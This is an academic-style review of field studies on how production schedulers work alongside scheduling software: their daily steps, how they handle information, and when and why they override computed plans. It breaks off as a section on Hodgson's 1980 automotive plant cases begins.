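McKay and Buzacott (2000), in *The application of computerized production control systems in job shop environments*, used two field studies to divide the scheduler's daily work into seven steps. The last column of the table below shows how much of each step software could do. Wiers and McKay directly discuss the division of labor between scheduler and software for steps 3 and 7, and the other entries follow from their descriptions of what the scheduler does.

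| Step | What the scheduler does | What software could take over |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the situation | Checks changes in shipping requirements, the last 24 hours' production and the current stock | Collecting and filtering the numbers, but not the news that nobody typed in |
| 2. Identify crises | Picks out the most constrained or most important work | Flagging shortages and late orders, while the scheduler decides which are crises |
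| 3. Deal with the crises | Resequences jobs, or changes crews, quantities, dates, materials or machines | Resequencing, but not negotiating the changes |
| 4. Update the schedule | Fits the other work around the urgent jobs and compares the result with existing plans | Nearly all of the calculation |
| 5. Identify future problems | Looks for later work that no longer fits | Finding conflicts in the recorded data, but not unrecorded risks |
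| 6. Deal with the future problems | Resequences again, and relaxes constraints if that fails | Resequencing and testing options, but not getting people to agree to them |
| 7. Schedule by rote | Places the remaining routine work mechanically | All of it |

In an invented example of the sequence, a press runs eight hours a day and is fully booked for today and tomorrow. In the morning the scheduler checks the overnight numbers (step 1) and finds that a customer is about to run out of a part that takes four hours to make (step 2). She puts this job first (step 3). When she updates the schedule, four hours of today's work move to tomorrow (step 4), which now has twelve hours of work in an eight-hour day (step 5).

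Reordering the jobs can't fit twenty hours of work into sixteen, but the scheduler can ask for four hours of overtime, send a job to another machine or phone a customer who might wait (step 6). Once she has an answer, she uses a simple rule to schedule the work that isn't urgent, such as parts for stock (step 7). Wiers and McKay call the urgent job an anchor point, and everything else has to fit around it.

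At the factory that inspired the model, the scheduler also had to keep to a timetable. He might have to finish the first two steps by 6:30 in the morning, before the day-shift supervisors arrived. He then had until 6:50, when a production status meeting began, to resequence and update the schedule while the supervisors were available. The workers came at 7:00, and he had to finish the remaining steps before the full production meeting at 8:00. A program that took half an hour to find an excellent sequence would have been too slow, because he had only twenty minutes to discuss it with the supervisors.

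McKay and Buzacott concluded that analytical and algorithmic aids have limited benefits in a typical job shop. They thought computers could help more by dealing with information overload, picking out the signals that matter, and helping the scheduler solve problems. The seven steps suggest why analytical and algorithmic aids have limited benefits. Software can take over step 7 completely, but by then only work without critical constraints is left, so a better sequence improves little. A better sequence would help a good deal in steps 3 and 6, but there the scheduler may gain more from an extra crew or a later date.

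This seems too pessimistic about steps 4 to 6. Van der Krogt and colleagues argue that someone who schedules by hand is too busy running the factory to explore many alternatives, whereas a program can quickly recalculate the schedule with another machine or more orders. When they added and removed tools in a prototype model of part of a plant at the chip maker Intel, the production manager saw important patterns for the first time. In the example of the press, such a program could compare overtime with a second machine before the scheduler picked up the phone, though she would still have to make the phone call.

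McKay and Buzacott had few other results to compare theirs with. They note that some software vendors avoid job shops whenever possible, that vendors do not share how customers use their tools, and that few customers review a tool impartially after paying for it. Their study considered computer scheduling aids, but the seven steps describe a person's working day and do not include how often schedulers changed computed plans.

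### How far the evidence reaches

The length of McKay's stays made some of these findings possible. A visitor who spends one day with a scheduler will probably see the political schedule. A scheduler is unlikely to mention a colleague's drinking in a questionnaire, and a schedule he passes on by word of mouth leaves no record. The routine also changes with the calendar. For example, the scheduler may get a new short-term forecast every Friday and a new long-term forecast in the last week of the month. A researcher sees at most one month-end in two weeks and about six in six months, though even six months doesn't cover every season.

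McKay spent so much time at each site that he could study very few. The 10 percent and 30 percent figures describe particular people in particular factories and cannot be generalized to industry as a whole. The factories were also not typical. Wiers and McKay say that his thesis dealt with shops where both the information and the execution of the plan are highly uncertain, which they call "the worst of all possible worlds" for a scheduling system. A plant with reliable machines and steady orders would presumably have fewer exceptions and need less enriched data.

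Much of the commentary also comes from people close to the work. McKay coauthored the two reviews that describe it in most detail. MacCarthy, an independent reader, found the studies noteworthy, but he was summarizing the same fieldwork. Van der Krogt and his coauthors cite McKay for the idea that schedulers mainly anticipate problems, so their agreement on that point is not a second observation. However, they encountered forgotten constraints and faulty data in their own projects, which makes their account of those problems separate evidence.

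The studies are weakest on whether the scheduler's decisions were good. McKay recorded what the scheduler decided and what information he used, but a decision made for a sensible reason can still turn out badly. Wiers and McKay warn that schedulers' mental models easily become inaccurate because it is very hard to trace the effects of an action in a production system. They also cite Kleinmuntz (1990), who suggested that people trust their own judgment over a decision technique partly because they believe, possibly wrongly, that more mental effort improves performance, especially when they are confident of their expertise.

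Experience does not necessarily correct such errors. If a scheduler keeps a worker off critical jobs and the jobs go well, he will probably think he was right, but he never finds out how that worker would have done. To learn whether his caution helped, someone would have to compare results with and without it, or at least record how often the trouble he expected occurred.

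## Shorter field studies across several factories

Kenneth McKay spent long periods at two factories and described them in detail. Other researchers spent days rather than months with each scheduler, so they could cover more people and more kinds of production. If schedulers elsewhere also collect unrecorded information, prepare for trouble and deal with exceptions themselves, these habits are probably not unique to the places McKay visited.

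### Routine work and exceptions

Vincent Wiers wrote his 1997 doctoral thesis at Eindhoven on how schedulers and software interact, and much of his early work concerned how to divide the job between them. He and van der Schaaf approached this by comparing the characteristics of human schedulers and scheduling systems. As Larco, Wiers and Fransoo later described it in *Scheduling the scheduling task* (2013), their model separates repetitive, mechanical tasks from exceptions, which require human problem solving. A company can give the repetitive tasks to software and leave the exceptions to the scheduler.

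Schedulers may prefer this division too. Wiers and McKay cite Donald Norman, who writes about how people use machines. He argued in 1988 that people want direct control over critical, novel or poorly specified problems, but would rather have a program do laborious or repetitive work.

The difficulty is finding the exceptions. Suppose a plant has 40 orders for next week. A program can place 36 of them by a simple rule, but the other four need special treatment, for example because the cartons for one order came from the printer with the wrong label. If nobody has entered the carton problem, the program will place that order like any other. The software then saves the scheduler the work of placing orders, but the scheduler still has to check all 40 to find the four exceptions.

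Wiers and van der Schaaf used four case studies to illustrate their framework. Case studies can show that a framework describes real factories, but to show that this division of work is better than another, somebody would have to try both in comparable factories. The framework also concerns how a company should design the scheduler's job, not how often schedulers changed a computed plan.

Wiers (1997), in *Decision support systems for production scheduling tasks*, applied a related design method at a large bulk terminal, a site that handles unpackaged cargo. In the method's five steps, the designer analyzes the production process, analyzes the scheduler's task, redesigns that task, designs the software and installs it. The order matters because the designer decides what the scheduler should do before deciding what the program should compute. Wiers reported the first three steps in this article,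 which covers the period before the new software existed.

### How far the floor can follow a plan

Wiers and van der Schaaf concluded that the right division of work depends on the type of production unit, the part of a factory that someone schedules as a whole. Wiers distinguished four types by how much uncertainty the unit faces and how well people on the floor can recover from a disturbance by themselves.

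Shops that face the same uncertainty can differ in whether the crew can recover from a disruption without the scheduler. When a filling machine stops for two hours in one shop, the crew moves the bottles to a second machine, works through part of the backlog before the end of the shift, and tells the scheduler afterward. In another shop, each product can run on only one line, so the crew has to wait and the scheduler has to find a solution.

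| Type of shop | Uncertainty | Recovery on the floor | What to expect of a computed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Low | Little, and little need for it | The floor can follow it in detail |
| Social | Low | High | The floor can follow it, but could also settle some details itself |
| Stress | High | Low | It breaks often, and the scheduler has to react each time |
| Sociotechnical | High | High | Its details soon go out of date, and the floor works around the trouble |

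Romero-Silva and colleagues describe the expectations for smooth, stress and sociotechnical shops. The entry for the social shop follows from its two characteristics.

Uncertainty strongly limits how far ahead a detailed plan is useful. Suppose a shop has a 1 in 200 chance each hour of an event that upsets the planned sequence, regardless of what happened in earlier hours. Its chance of getting through a 40-hour week without an upset is $0.995^{40}$, or about 82 percent. If the hourly chance is 1 in 20, that falls to $0.95^{40}$, or about 13 percent, so a detailed sequence made on Monday morning will probably be upset before Friday afternoon.

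Good recovery on the floor gets the work done when the software's sequence fails, but it does not make the sequence last any longer. A sociotechnical shop could therefore ship every order on time while hardly ever running that sequence. A researcher who measured only how closely the floor kept to the sequence would count this as a failure.

Romero-Silva and colleagues report that Wiers (2009) and Kjellsdotter (2012) both used the scheme to study APS software, and both found that the software suited smooth shops better than sociotechnical ones, where constant changes made it hard to produce feasible schedules. This supports the contrast between two opposite corners of the table, but it does not separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of recovery, because the two types differ in both. Separating them would require comparing smooth shops with social ones, or stress shops with sociotechnical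 ones.

The timing of the classification would also matter, because someone who already knows that a computed plan failed can usually find some uncertainty to blame. In a strict test, the researcher would classify each shop before the software arrived and then record how much of each plan the workers carried out. One of the two tests also came from Wiers himself.

A survey by de Snoo, van Wezel and Jorna (2011) bears only on uncertainty. According to Larco and colleagues, 45 percent of the respondents thought it more important to respond quickly to the people who depend on the schedule than to optimize it. Where uncertainty was high, the figure was 55 percent. Because the overall figure includes the high-uncertainty shops, the gap between them and the other shops must be more than ten points. Wiers's scheme would suggest a difference in this direction, but the survey recorded stated priorities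 and did not measure how much of a plan the shop floor followed.

It is unclear how many factories belong to each type. MacCarthy cites a 1994 survey by Halsall and colleagues of smaller British manufacturers, many of which frequently had to adjust or override their schedules because conditions inside or outside the company were unstable. This suggests that many such companies were not smooth shops. But the survey covered schedules in general, and many of those may have been made by hand.

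### Collecting information and passing it on

In *Investigating the Work of Industrial Schedulers through Field Study* (1999), Crawford, MacCarthy and Wilson reviewed earlier work on scheduling practice and found few clearly reported and justified methods. Their group at Nottingham developed its own methods for observing schedulers, analyzing their decisions and interviewing the people around them.

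Jackson, Wilson and MacCarthy used this approach for a model of scheduling published in 2004. They watched seven schedulers at work in four companies, asked them to go back over past decisions, and had them check the findings. Some of the schedulers worked alone and others in teams. Some had up-to-date software, while others had to manage with old systems.

MacCarthy, who developed the model with two others, reports that the schedulers nevertheless did much the same kinds of work. They had formal tasks, such as keeping the plant loaded with work, and tasks the job required whether or not anyone had written them down, such as checking data from different sources against each other. They also compensated for failures elsewhere, for example when a material ran short because someone had ordered it late.

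In the model, the scheduler is a "hub and filter" for information. In an invented case, a supplier phones to say that a delivery of resin will be six hours late. The scheduler finds that there is enough resin for the day shift, moves the evening job to the next morning and gives the new instruction to the evening supervisor, the only person who needs it. The scheduler does not tell the sales department, because the order is not due until Friday.

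This resembles what McKay saw, as does the Nottingham group's description of schedulers as people who predict problems as well as solve them. But McKay's scheduler built his schedules himself, whereas most of the Nottingham schedulers started from a computed one and evidently still had to collect news and get people to cooperate. The model is qualitative, so it does not show how often they repaired or overrode the system's schedules. The schedulers' own checks of the model are good evidence that it describes their work accurately, but much weaker evidence that the work helped.

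Jackson and her coauthors suggested that schedulers spend more time on information than on decisions, but they had not timed it. Larco, Fransoo and Wiers (2017), in *Scheduling the scheduling task*, timed schedulers at a large chemical company that schedules its European plants from a single office. Four researchers sat with the schedulers for 19 eight-hour shifts and logged 1,595 activities, each with its start and end time. The abstract gives the number of schedulers as seven, but the text and a table give eight. Each scheduler was responsible for one to four plants and 20 to 500 products.

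| Role | Average share of the shift | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational: obtaining and passing on information | 50.5% | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Decisional: scheduling and rescheduling | 27.1% | 6.0% | 53.8% |
| Monitoring: watching stocks, production and deliveries | 10.6% | 2.2% | 39.2% |
| Transactional: paperwork such as delivery notes | 4.6% | 0.0% | 19.7% |

These shares depend on how the researchers classified each activity, and one logged morning shows how hard classifying can be. At 9:35 a scheduler began comparing possible sequences of production orders. At 9:42 the scheduler broke off to ask the plant about its capacity and stocks, and at 9:51 asked a sales representative to delay some orders so that the plant would have enough capacity. The researchers classified the question to the plant as informational and the other two activities as decisional, though all three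 seem to have been part of making the same schedule.

The main result would hold even if all the monitoring time counted as decisional, because the decisional role would still come to less than 38 percent, well below the informational role. But if many of the informational tasks were questions that a scheduler had to ask before making a decision, deciding took up more of the day than the table shows.

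About a quarter of the tasks in the log were interrupted before the scheduler could finish them, usually because the scheduler switched to something else. Larco and colleagues estimate that schedulers could choose when to start about 85 percent of their tasks, mainly because so many requests came by e-mail. It is uncertain whether most tasks began with a request from someone else, because the published article and the 2013 working paper, both based on 19 shifts, differ on this. In the article, requests from others outnumber tasks that schedulers started on their own initiative, by 17.8 to 10.9 per shift. In the working paper, the schedulers themselves started 61 percent of the tasks.

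In the working paper, the researchers compared how often seven schedulers said they did certain activities with how often they were seen doing them, and found no correlation. Seven people is a very small sample for detecting a correlation, but the result is still a reason to trust observation over interviews and questionnaires for learning how schedulers spend their time.

Larco and colleagues take all this information work as a sign that the company's information systems did not support other people well enough. Two schedulers, for instance, had to tell sales representatives the status of orders because the company's central system was slow to update. If that is typical, better systems could take over much of the scheduler's role as an information hub. The scheduler in Yishai Boasson's case study, however, valued having to get information from people instead of from his screen, because it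 kept him up to date on the factory and on good terms with the people he would need when something went wrong. For the same reason, he printed the finished schedule and carried it to the floor himself.

Where the schedulers worked may explain part of the difference. Boasson's scheduler worked inside the plant he scheduled. The chemical company's schedulers worked away from the plants, so they could not learn much by walking around, and much of what reached them was routine questions by e-mail.

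### One scheduler and a "clipboard"

Boasson studied a scheduler he calls Bob, who had worked for two years at a maker of liquid chemical solutions. Bob scheduled a plant near Washington, D.C., that had four production lines. He collected demand figures all week and built the next week's schedule on Wednesday evening. Boasson interviewed him by phone, watched for about seven hours as Bob built one schedule and explained his thinking aloud, and returned the next day for a four-hour interview.

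Boasson expected Bob to sort the jobs by a rule from operations research, such as earliest due date first, and then work down the list. Some psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, had found that people often choose in a similar way, by comparing options on one important attribute and ignoring the rest.

He did sort them by how many days the stock of each product would last, which is close to sorting by due date. But he used the list only to find jobs on the screen. On one line he picked candidates by their chemical makeup and scheduled a candidate if it met all the constraints. Then he reviewed the day and the week and moved jobs where necessary. Boasson identifies this as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough.

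Suppose product P will run out in two days, Q in three and R in four. A scheduler who sorts by urgency starts with P. A scheduler like Bob might look at R first, because it is chemically similar to the product now on the line. If the packages for R are in the warehouse and the day's limit on changeovers allows it, he schedules R without comparing it with P. He then has to catch any risk of P running out when he reviews the week. The schedule depends on which product he looks at first, so two schedulers with the same constraints could produce quite different weekly schedules. Bob said his colleagues at other plants sorted and selected jobs differently.

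Boasson concludes that Bob's behavior contradicted both operations research and cognitive psychology. This is too strong, because satisficing is a well-known idea in the psychology of decisions, and Boasson cites Simon's work on it from the 1950s. Bob's behavior contradicted Boasson's expectation that one school's prediction would carry over to scheduling. It is also hard to judge from one evening whether he always worked this way.

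The study is more informative about why Bob avoided the software's scheduling functions. The program could generate a schedule, but Bob used it as what Boasson calls a graphic "clipboard", entering the data and placing the jobs himself. This is closest to a bypass, since he wasn't repairing or overriding a computed schedule, although he still made his own schedule on the program's screen.

The program lacked most of the constraints Bob worked with, including the limit on truck weight, the order in which some products had to run, the operators' breaks and the number of changeovers allowed in a day. Unlike the crew's attitude in McKay's study, these were ordinary facts that Boasson thought somebody could document and enter, but nobody had. A company that saw Bob ignore the program might blame his habits, even though the program had never had the data to make a usable schedule for his plant.

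Entering the constraints would still have required agreement on what they were. Head office thought cost-benefit analysis should settle the number of shifts and changeovers before scheduling began, but Bob considered both open to discussion while he worked. Entering them as fixed limits would have ruled out some of the solutions he usually considered.

Bob also left slack in the schedule on purpose. He expected the first two days or so to go to plan and the last two to turn out differently. A four-hour request from another plant changes only Thursday if Thursday has four spare hours, but it delays work on all the days that follow if every hour of the week is full. During the study, another plant asked for help after running out of packaging. Slack also let Bob decide whether to do such favors, which he regarded as a social advantage.

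This is the kind of foresight McKay described, and it has turned up elsewhere. MacCarthy summarizes a 2001 study by Webster at a maker of cutting tools, where the scheduler, Bob, worked largely by hand and tried hard to catch problems early. Unlike the schedulers in earlier accounts, Bob said he never had to enforce his schedule. A committee of managers approved it each week, and workers on the floor kept to it.

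### How much the agreement is worth

Several of McKay's observations recur in these studies. Schedulers spend much of their day handling information, look ahead for trouble and treat some constraints as negotiable. They do this whether or not they have a computed schedule, in industries as different as chemicals and cutting tools. The studies cannot establish how common these behaviors are.

None of the researchers picked sites at random. Larco and colleagues chose schedulers who had at least three months' experience and were available on the days needed. Boasson looked for someone who used a scheduling program, and found him at a plant that did markedly better than the company's other plants. Even a random sample of four companies, the number in the Nottingham study, would be weak evidence about companies in general. If only half of all companies had a certain pattern, there would still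 be a one in sixteen chance that four companies picked at random all had it.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Wiers worked on the classification of shops, one of its tests and the time-use study, and he wrote reviews of the field with both McKay and Crawford. MacCarthy helped to develop the Nottingham methods and the 2004 model, and then wrote the account of them cited here. Larco and colleagues sorted their observations into roles taken mostly from that model, so their log was a poor test of whether these are the right roles. It could have shown that the model's developers were wrong about how much time each role takes, but it did not. Boasson belonged to neither group, though he had read their work before he met Bob.

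Harvey's larger 2001 study of production supervisors at twelve small and medium-sized companies that made goods to order found more variety. According to MacCarthy, the supervisors' functions and the limits of their jobs differed considerably even between companies that looked alike. But Harvey, like McKay, found that informal arrangements were important in making the formal systems work.

Short visits also miss what happens to a schedule after it is built. Boasson watched Bob build one on Wednesday evening and discussed it with him on Thursday, but the repairs Bob expected to make came later, when nobody was there to record them.

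## Measured decisions and whether schedulers' changes help

It often takes days or weeks to see whether a scheduler's decision helped, and few researchers have recorded both the decisions and their results. Vincent Wiers recorded both for four production schedulers at a truck manufacturer. He published a quantitative model of their behavior in 1996.

Wiers and McKay's summary of the study does not mention any program that proposed schedules to the four schedulers. The study's results are therefore best read as evidence about scheduling decisions in general. They do not show how often the schedulers changed a computed plan, or what happened when they did.

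### Four schedulers at a truck manufacturer

Wiers's model had three kinds of variables. Performance variables describe how well a production unit does, action variables describe what its scheduler decides, and disturbance variables describe events that disrupt the work. For example, these might be the number of late orders in a week, the hours of overtime the scheduler arranges, and the hours lost to breakdowns.

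If a study leaves out disturbances, a scheduler's helpful action can look harmful. Suppose a quiet week ends with 4 late orders, and a week with a major breakdown would end with 12 without overtime. The scheduler arranges overtime after every breakdown, which reduces the 12 to 8. Someone who compares only actions and performance will find twice as many late orders in the weeks with overtime, and may conclude that overtime makes orders late.

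Recording the breakdowns corrects this only if the scheduler doesn't always respond to them in the same way. If he always arranges overtime, the records contain no breakdown week without overtime, so no calculation can recover the 12.

Studying several schedulers helps because they may respond differently to the same problem. At the truck manufacturer, schedulers who controlled equal production units behaved quite differently, so the state of the unit did not by itself determine what they did. Some may have made worse decisions than others, or several ways of running such a unit may have worked about equally well. Nominally equal units can also differ in ways that a quantitative model would probably omit, such as crew skill.

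Wiers also found that a good schedule did not guarantee good performance. The easiest way to judge an override is to score the schedule before and after the scheduler's change. But if the score is a poor predictor of how the factory then performs, a change may have helped even if it lowered the score, or done nothing even if it raised it.

Some actions helped in the short term but caused problems later. For example, a scheduler might add next week's bracket orders to this week's batch, saving two set-ups. The extra brackets use up steel that another order needs the following Tuesday, and that order ships three days late. Records that end on Friday show only the benefit. The scheduler may also remember only the benefit, particularly if he blames the steel supplier for the late order.

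Wiers's discussion of his method made clear how difficult it is to build a reliable quantitative model of production scheduling. A simple equation, which is not his, shows one reason. To allow for delayed effects, the late orders in week $t$ have to depend on what the scheduler did in earlier weeks as well:

$$L_t = a + b_0A_t + b_1A_{t-1} + b_2A_{t-2} + cD_t$$

Here $L$ is the number of late orders, $A$ is the amount of one action, such as overtime, and $D$ is the amount of disturbance. If the action helps at first and hurts later, $b_0$ is negative and $b_1$ or $b_2$ is positive. With five kinds of action and three kinds of disturbance, the equation has 19 unknown numbers. A year of weekly records from one scheduler provides only about 50 observations for estimating them. Combining records from four schedulers provides about 200, but this assumes that an action has the same effect in all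 four units.

Wiers and McKay cite work from the mid-1990s showing that scheduling performance is very hard to measure. One can check that a schedule is feasible and that no small change would obviously improve it, but Wiers and McKay doubt that anyone can set objective criteria beyond that.

### Safety margins without feedback

In research published in 1992 and 1994, den Boer studied material planners, who use MRP to decide when to order parts and how many. The planners set control parameters, including safety stock (extra parts kept in case of trouble) and safety time (how many days parts should arrive before they are needed). Changing a parameter shifts the program's later proposals for that part, but it is neither a repair nor an override.

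Den Boer's model covered performance, actions, disturbances and the environment. It was "paramorphic", a term Hoffman introduced in 1960 for a model that reproduces a person's judgments but isn't meant to describe the thinking behind them. For example, the equation $S = 1 + 0.5L$ might accurately predict $S$, the days of safety time a planner sets, from $L$, the number of late deliveries among the last ten. The planner may never have counted late deliveries, and may just add a day whenever the assembly foreman complains.

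Den Boer concluded that planners lacked feedback when they set safety time and safety stock. At several plants in the Netherlands, they often had no simple, regular report that combined performance and process information for each type of part.

An invented example shows what they could miss. Assembly uses 20 castings a day, and the planner has set five days of safety time, so the plant normally holds 100 extra castings. Of the last 50 deliveries, 47 came on time, two were a day late and one was two days late. Two days of safety time would have covered all three delays with 60 fewer castings in stock.

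The planner knows only that assembly never ran out, which would also have been true with a two-day margin. With a one-day margin, assembly would have run short once and somebody would have complained. Because people complain more readily about shortages than about surplus stock, she will probably increase such margins more often than she reduces them.

As a remedy, Den Boer proposed measuring performance, the frequency of disturbances and the effect of the parameters for every type of part, and giving the results to the planner responsible. Den Boer expected this to help planners diagnose problems more systematically, but tests of prototype systems were still under way.

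Padded margins also complicate counts of rejected proposals. A planner who wants parts early can add a week of safety time and then accept every order the program proposes. Her override count would be zero, even though her judgment shaped the whole plan.

### Planners who neglected MRP proposals

By 2008 many researchers had argued that planning software was generally inadequate, but it was unclear how far planners disregarded it. Fransoo and Wiers (2008), in *An empirical investigation of the neglect of MRP information by production planners*, compared planners' decisions with the system's proposals in a setting where the system's model represented reality adequately. The planners still neglected the proposals systematically and to a large extent, and more so when the planning problem was more complex.

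Unlike the truck study, this evidence concerns computed plans directly. The model was adequate, so the factory could presumably have carried out most of the proposals, and planners who neglected them were probably not repairing impossible plans. But comparing decisions with proposals does not show whether a planner overrode the system or bypassed it. Suppose the program proposes ordering 400 housings in week 12 and the planner orders 600 in week 11. She may have read the proposal and rejected it, or worked from a spreadsheet without opening the proposal.

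Planners may have neglected more proposals when problems were complex because such problems involve more facts that the planner knows and the program does not. For example, a model can represent stocks, lead times and demand adequately but lack the news that a supplier's workers are about to strike. Planners may also trust the program less on complex problems because it is harder to see why it proposes what it does.

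Workload and complexity could matter as well. *Action variety of planners*, a report from Eindhoven University of Technology, contrasts two predictions. Behavioral scientists have concluded that people fall back on routine and vary their actions less as complexity and workload increase, whereas control theory suggests that more complex problems require more varied actions. Records of planners' actions could help to test these predictions. A planner who orders everything a week early whenever she is busy is following a routine, while one who advances some orders, splits others and leaves the rest unchanged seems to be responding to each case.

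Fransoo and Wiers studied how much planners neglected the system, but did not establish whether this helped or hurt their companies. They also studied material ordering rather than job sequencing. A scheduler who sequences jobs at a machine has less time to think and sees the results sooner, so he may treat a computed plan differently.

### Mistrust and overconfidence

People may reject a good proposal because they expect too much of a program or of themselves. Kleinmuntz (1990) suggested that people believe mental effort improves results and are unwilling to settle for a technique they know to be imperfect. This can lead to worse results when their own judgment is even less accurate. If a program places 90 of 100 orders well and a scheduler working alone places 80 well, discarding the program's schedule because of its 10 mistakes doubles the number of badly placed orders. The scheduler would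 do better to correct those 10, provided he can find them.

In two experiments by Muir and Moray (1996), operators supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust in the automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. By analogy, a scheduler who sees a computed plan put one job on a press that the factory scrapped last year might delete that job in a few seconds, then doubt the rest of the plan.

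Such a reaction is not necessarily irrational, because a harmless mistake can be a sign of harmful ones. Suppose the scheduler thinks it equally likely that the program's data are well kept or badly kept. With badly kept data he would expect a visible mistake in six weeks out of ten, and with well-kept data in one week out of ten. After one visible mistake, the chance that the data are badly kept is

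$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

A scheduler who finds mistakes in part of the program's plan has good reason to check the rest. His mistrust becomes a bias if he keeps rejecting the program's schedules after someone has cleaned up the data and the mistakes have stopped. Muir and Moray found that trust changed very little with experience, which suggests that this could happen.

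Field data from forecasting are more encouraging. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarizes research combining two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People adjusted the forecasts less as the algorithms improved, so they could apparently detect better performance. But they reacted more strongly to errors when the forecasts came from an AI system.

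Whether people intervene also depends on the individual. Moray (1995) had people supervise a simulated factory and found that some scheduled parts of it by hand even when nothing was wrong, possibly to prevent faults, while others left the scheduling to the system. Moray attributed differences in their decisions to the mental models they had built through experience. Participants could not call suppliers or hear gossip, so private information about the factory cannot explain why only some of them intervened.

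Some schedulers fear that scheduling software could replace them, and these schedulers tend to find problems in its schedules that better modeling could hardly have prevented.

### Telling knowledge from mistrust

Schedulers can make the same override out of better knowledge, mistrust of the software or overconfidence. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would need the unedited computed plan, the scheduler's reason for each change, and a comparison of the actual result with what the unedited plan would have produced.

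| What to examine | If the scheduler knows more | If mistrust or overconfidence is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Where the changes occur | Mostly where the program lacks a relevant fact | Also where the program has all the relevant facts |
| The recorded reason | Usually a specific fact that somebody can check | Often a general doubt about the program |
| The result | Better on average than the unedited plan | No better on average, or worse |

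The scheduler should record the reason for a change before the result is known, because people can easily find a good reason for a change that turned out well. Even then, the reason does not show whether the change worked better than the alternative would have, and McKay's records also lacked this comparison. An experienced scheduler may also be right about a job without being able to say why.

Results are hard to compare because the factory never runs the plan the scheduler rejected. Suppose the computed plan puts an order on press 2 at 8:00, where it would take four hours. The scheduler doubts that press 2 will last the morning and moves the order to press 1, where it takes five.

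| What happens to press 2 | Order finishes if left on press 2 | Order finishes on press 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It runs all day | 12:00 | 13:00 |
| It stops from 9:00 to 14:00 | 17:00 | 13:00 |

The override saves four hours if the press stops and loses one if it doesn't. It saves time on average if the chance $p$ of a stop satisfies $4p > 1 - p$, or $p > 1/5$. If the scheduler makes ten such changes and press 2 stops on three of those days, he saves five hours. If it stops on only one of them, he loses five. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about his judgment.

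A researcher could replay the computed plan with the breakdowns that occurred. This works if the breakdowns would have happened regardless of which press ran the order. But the scheduler may have moved a heavy job because it could have broken press 2. If the press then keeps running, the replay will show that his change lost an hour, although it may have prevented a five-hour stop.

An experiment would avoid that problem by randomly choosing whether the factory followed the scheduler or the program each time he wanted to override a workable decision. It would have to leave out repairs of impossible plans, since the factory could not carry out the program's version. Managers might also refuse to leave an important customer's order to chance, and the experiment would then miss some of the overrides that matter most.

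The measure of success also has to include more than the quality of the schedule. Larco Martinelli, Fransoo and colleagues (2020) shadowed schedulers at a Fortune 500 company for *The scheduler's balancing act of sensing and reacting*, and they regard a timely response to requests and disruptions as paramount in the job. A scheduler who makes a slightly worse schedule but gives the sales department a reliable answer within ten minutes may help the company in a way that tardiness figures do not measure.

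Comparing results before and after a change of system is easier but much less informative. The business school IESE describes a factory where a new planning system gave planners more accurate information and closer links with the shop floor. In little more than two months, the backlog fell from 30,000 to 2,500 working hours. The planners still made decisions, so this does not show that a program should replace them. It also does not show whether their changes to plans were good, either before or after the new system was introduced.

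Records of what the unedited plan would have achieved could also help the schedulers themselves. Davis and Kotteman (1995) found that people in a production planning task used a decision rule more if they could compare their actual performance with what the rule would have achieved. Explaining how the rule affects performance also increased use, but somewhat less.

But feedback on results has risks in a complex task. Wiers and McKay cite 1993 research in which it impaired learning, and explain that people may start to worry about looking competent instead of becoming more competent. They report broad agreement that people also need some form of feedback on their reasoning. A scheduler who learns only that his changes lost nine hours last month does not know which changes to stop making.

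### Recent studies, and overrides outside factories

Factory studies with all three kinds of record are still rare. *Marrying math and mind* (2025), a review of production planning systems, finds that researchers in the field mainly design sophisticated algorithms. The review draws on forecasting research to cover the biases and habits of people who work with such systems.

Some new designs would at least make the records possible. *Algorithms for dynamic scheduling in manufacturing, towards digital factories* (2025) describes a program that reschedules work as events occur and logs every decision. It also shows the operator why it made each decision, including the slack used and the time left before the deadline, so that the operator can check or override it. The experiments used only a synthetic benchmark, so they include no overrides by real operators. According to the paper, disruptions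 in real shops are often more extreme and more closely connected than those in synthetic data.

*APEX* (2026) describes a scheduling system in which AI agents prepare data, compare scenarios and help to extend the model. Its computational study examines the trade-off between schedule quality and computing time. According to the paper, connecting planning decisions with feedback from the shop floor is still an open task for research and development. Without that connection, nobody can compare a scheduler's changes with their results.

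Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, found that craft workers who overruled an AI system drew on situational and sensory information that the system would not have used. They also acted on motives that were central to their craft but had little to do with economic efficiency. A factory scheduler who puts a job first as a favor to a colleague may have such a motive too, and researchers who compared only costs would count the favor as an error.

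Stores and warehouses have much better data than factories on overrides and their results. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket managers moved orders from busy days to quieter ones, apparently to save handling work that the ordering program ignored. Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse packers who departed from a program's instructions, sometimes because they knew a better way to pack and sometimes because the instructions were hard to follow. At another large retailer, according to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or uncertainty was high, but could do harm when they were under pressure from stakeholders. *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, in FM magazine, gives an example of such pressure. Managers overrode stocking recommendations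 about equally often for company-owned and independent stores, but only 7 percent of the overrides for company stores were downward, compared with 37 percent for independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less. The downward overrides for independent stores often left out products that would probably have sold.

These managers had the same model and presumably much the same skill for both kinds of store, so neither knowledge nor mistrust of the program explains the difference well. Factory schedulers also answer to people who want different things, but the similarity ends there. A packer can see the result of choosing a box within minutes, and the choice hardly affects the next parcel. A scheduler who moves one job changes when many others can run, and may alter what breaks, which customer phones and what the program proposes the next morning.

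## What happened when factories installed scheduling software

Accounts of software installations seldom record individual overrides and their results. They usually report whether people kept using the system, and sometimes how much of its output they changed. But they do describe factories where a program computed a schedule and people could reject it, which researchers could not observe in much of the earlier fieldwork.

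### A valid solution that failed

*On-Line Scheduling in the Production Environment* (Hodgson, 1980) presents two early cases from an automotive transmission plant with 7,000 employees, one as a failure and the other as a success. Hodgson wanted to identify what an on-line scheduling system needs to work with the people who run production.

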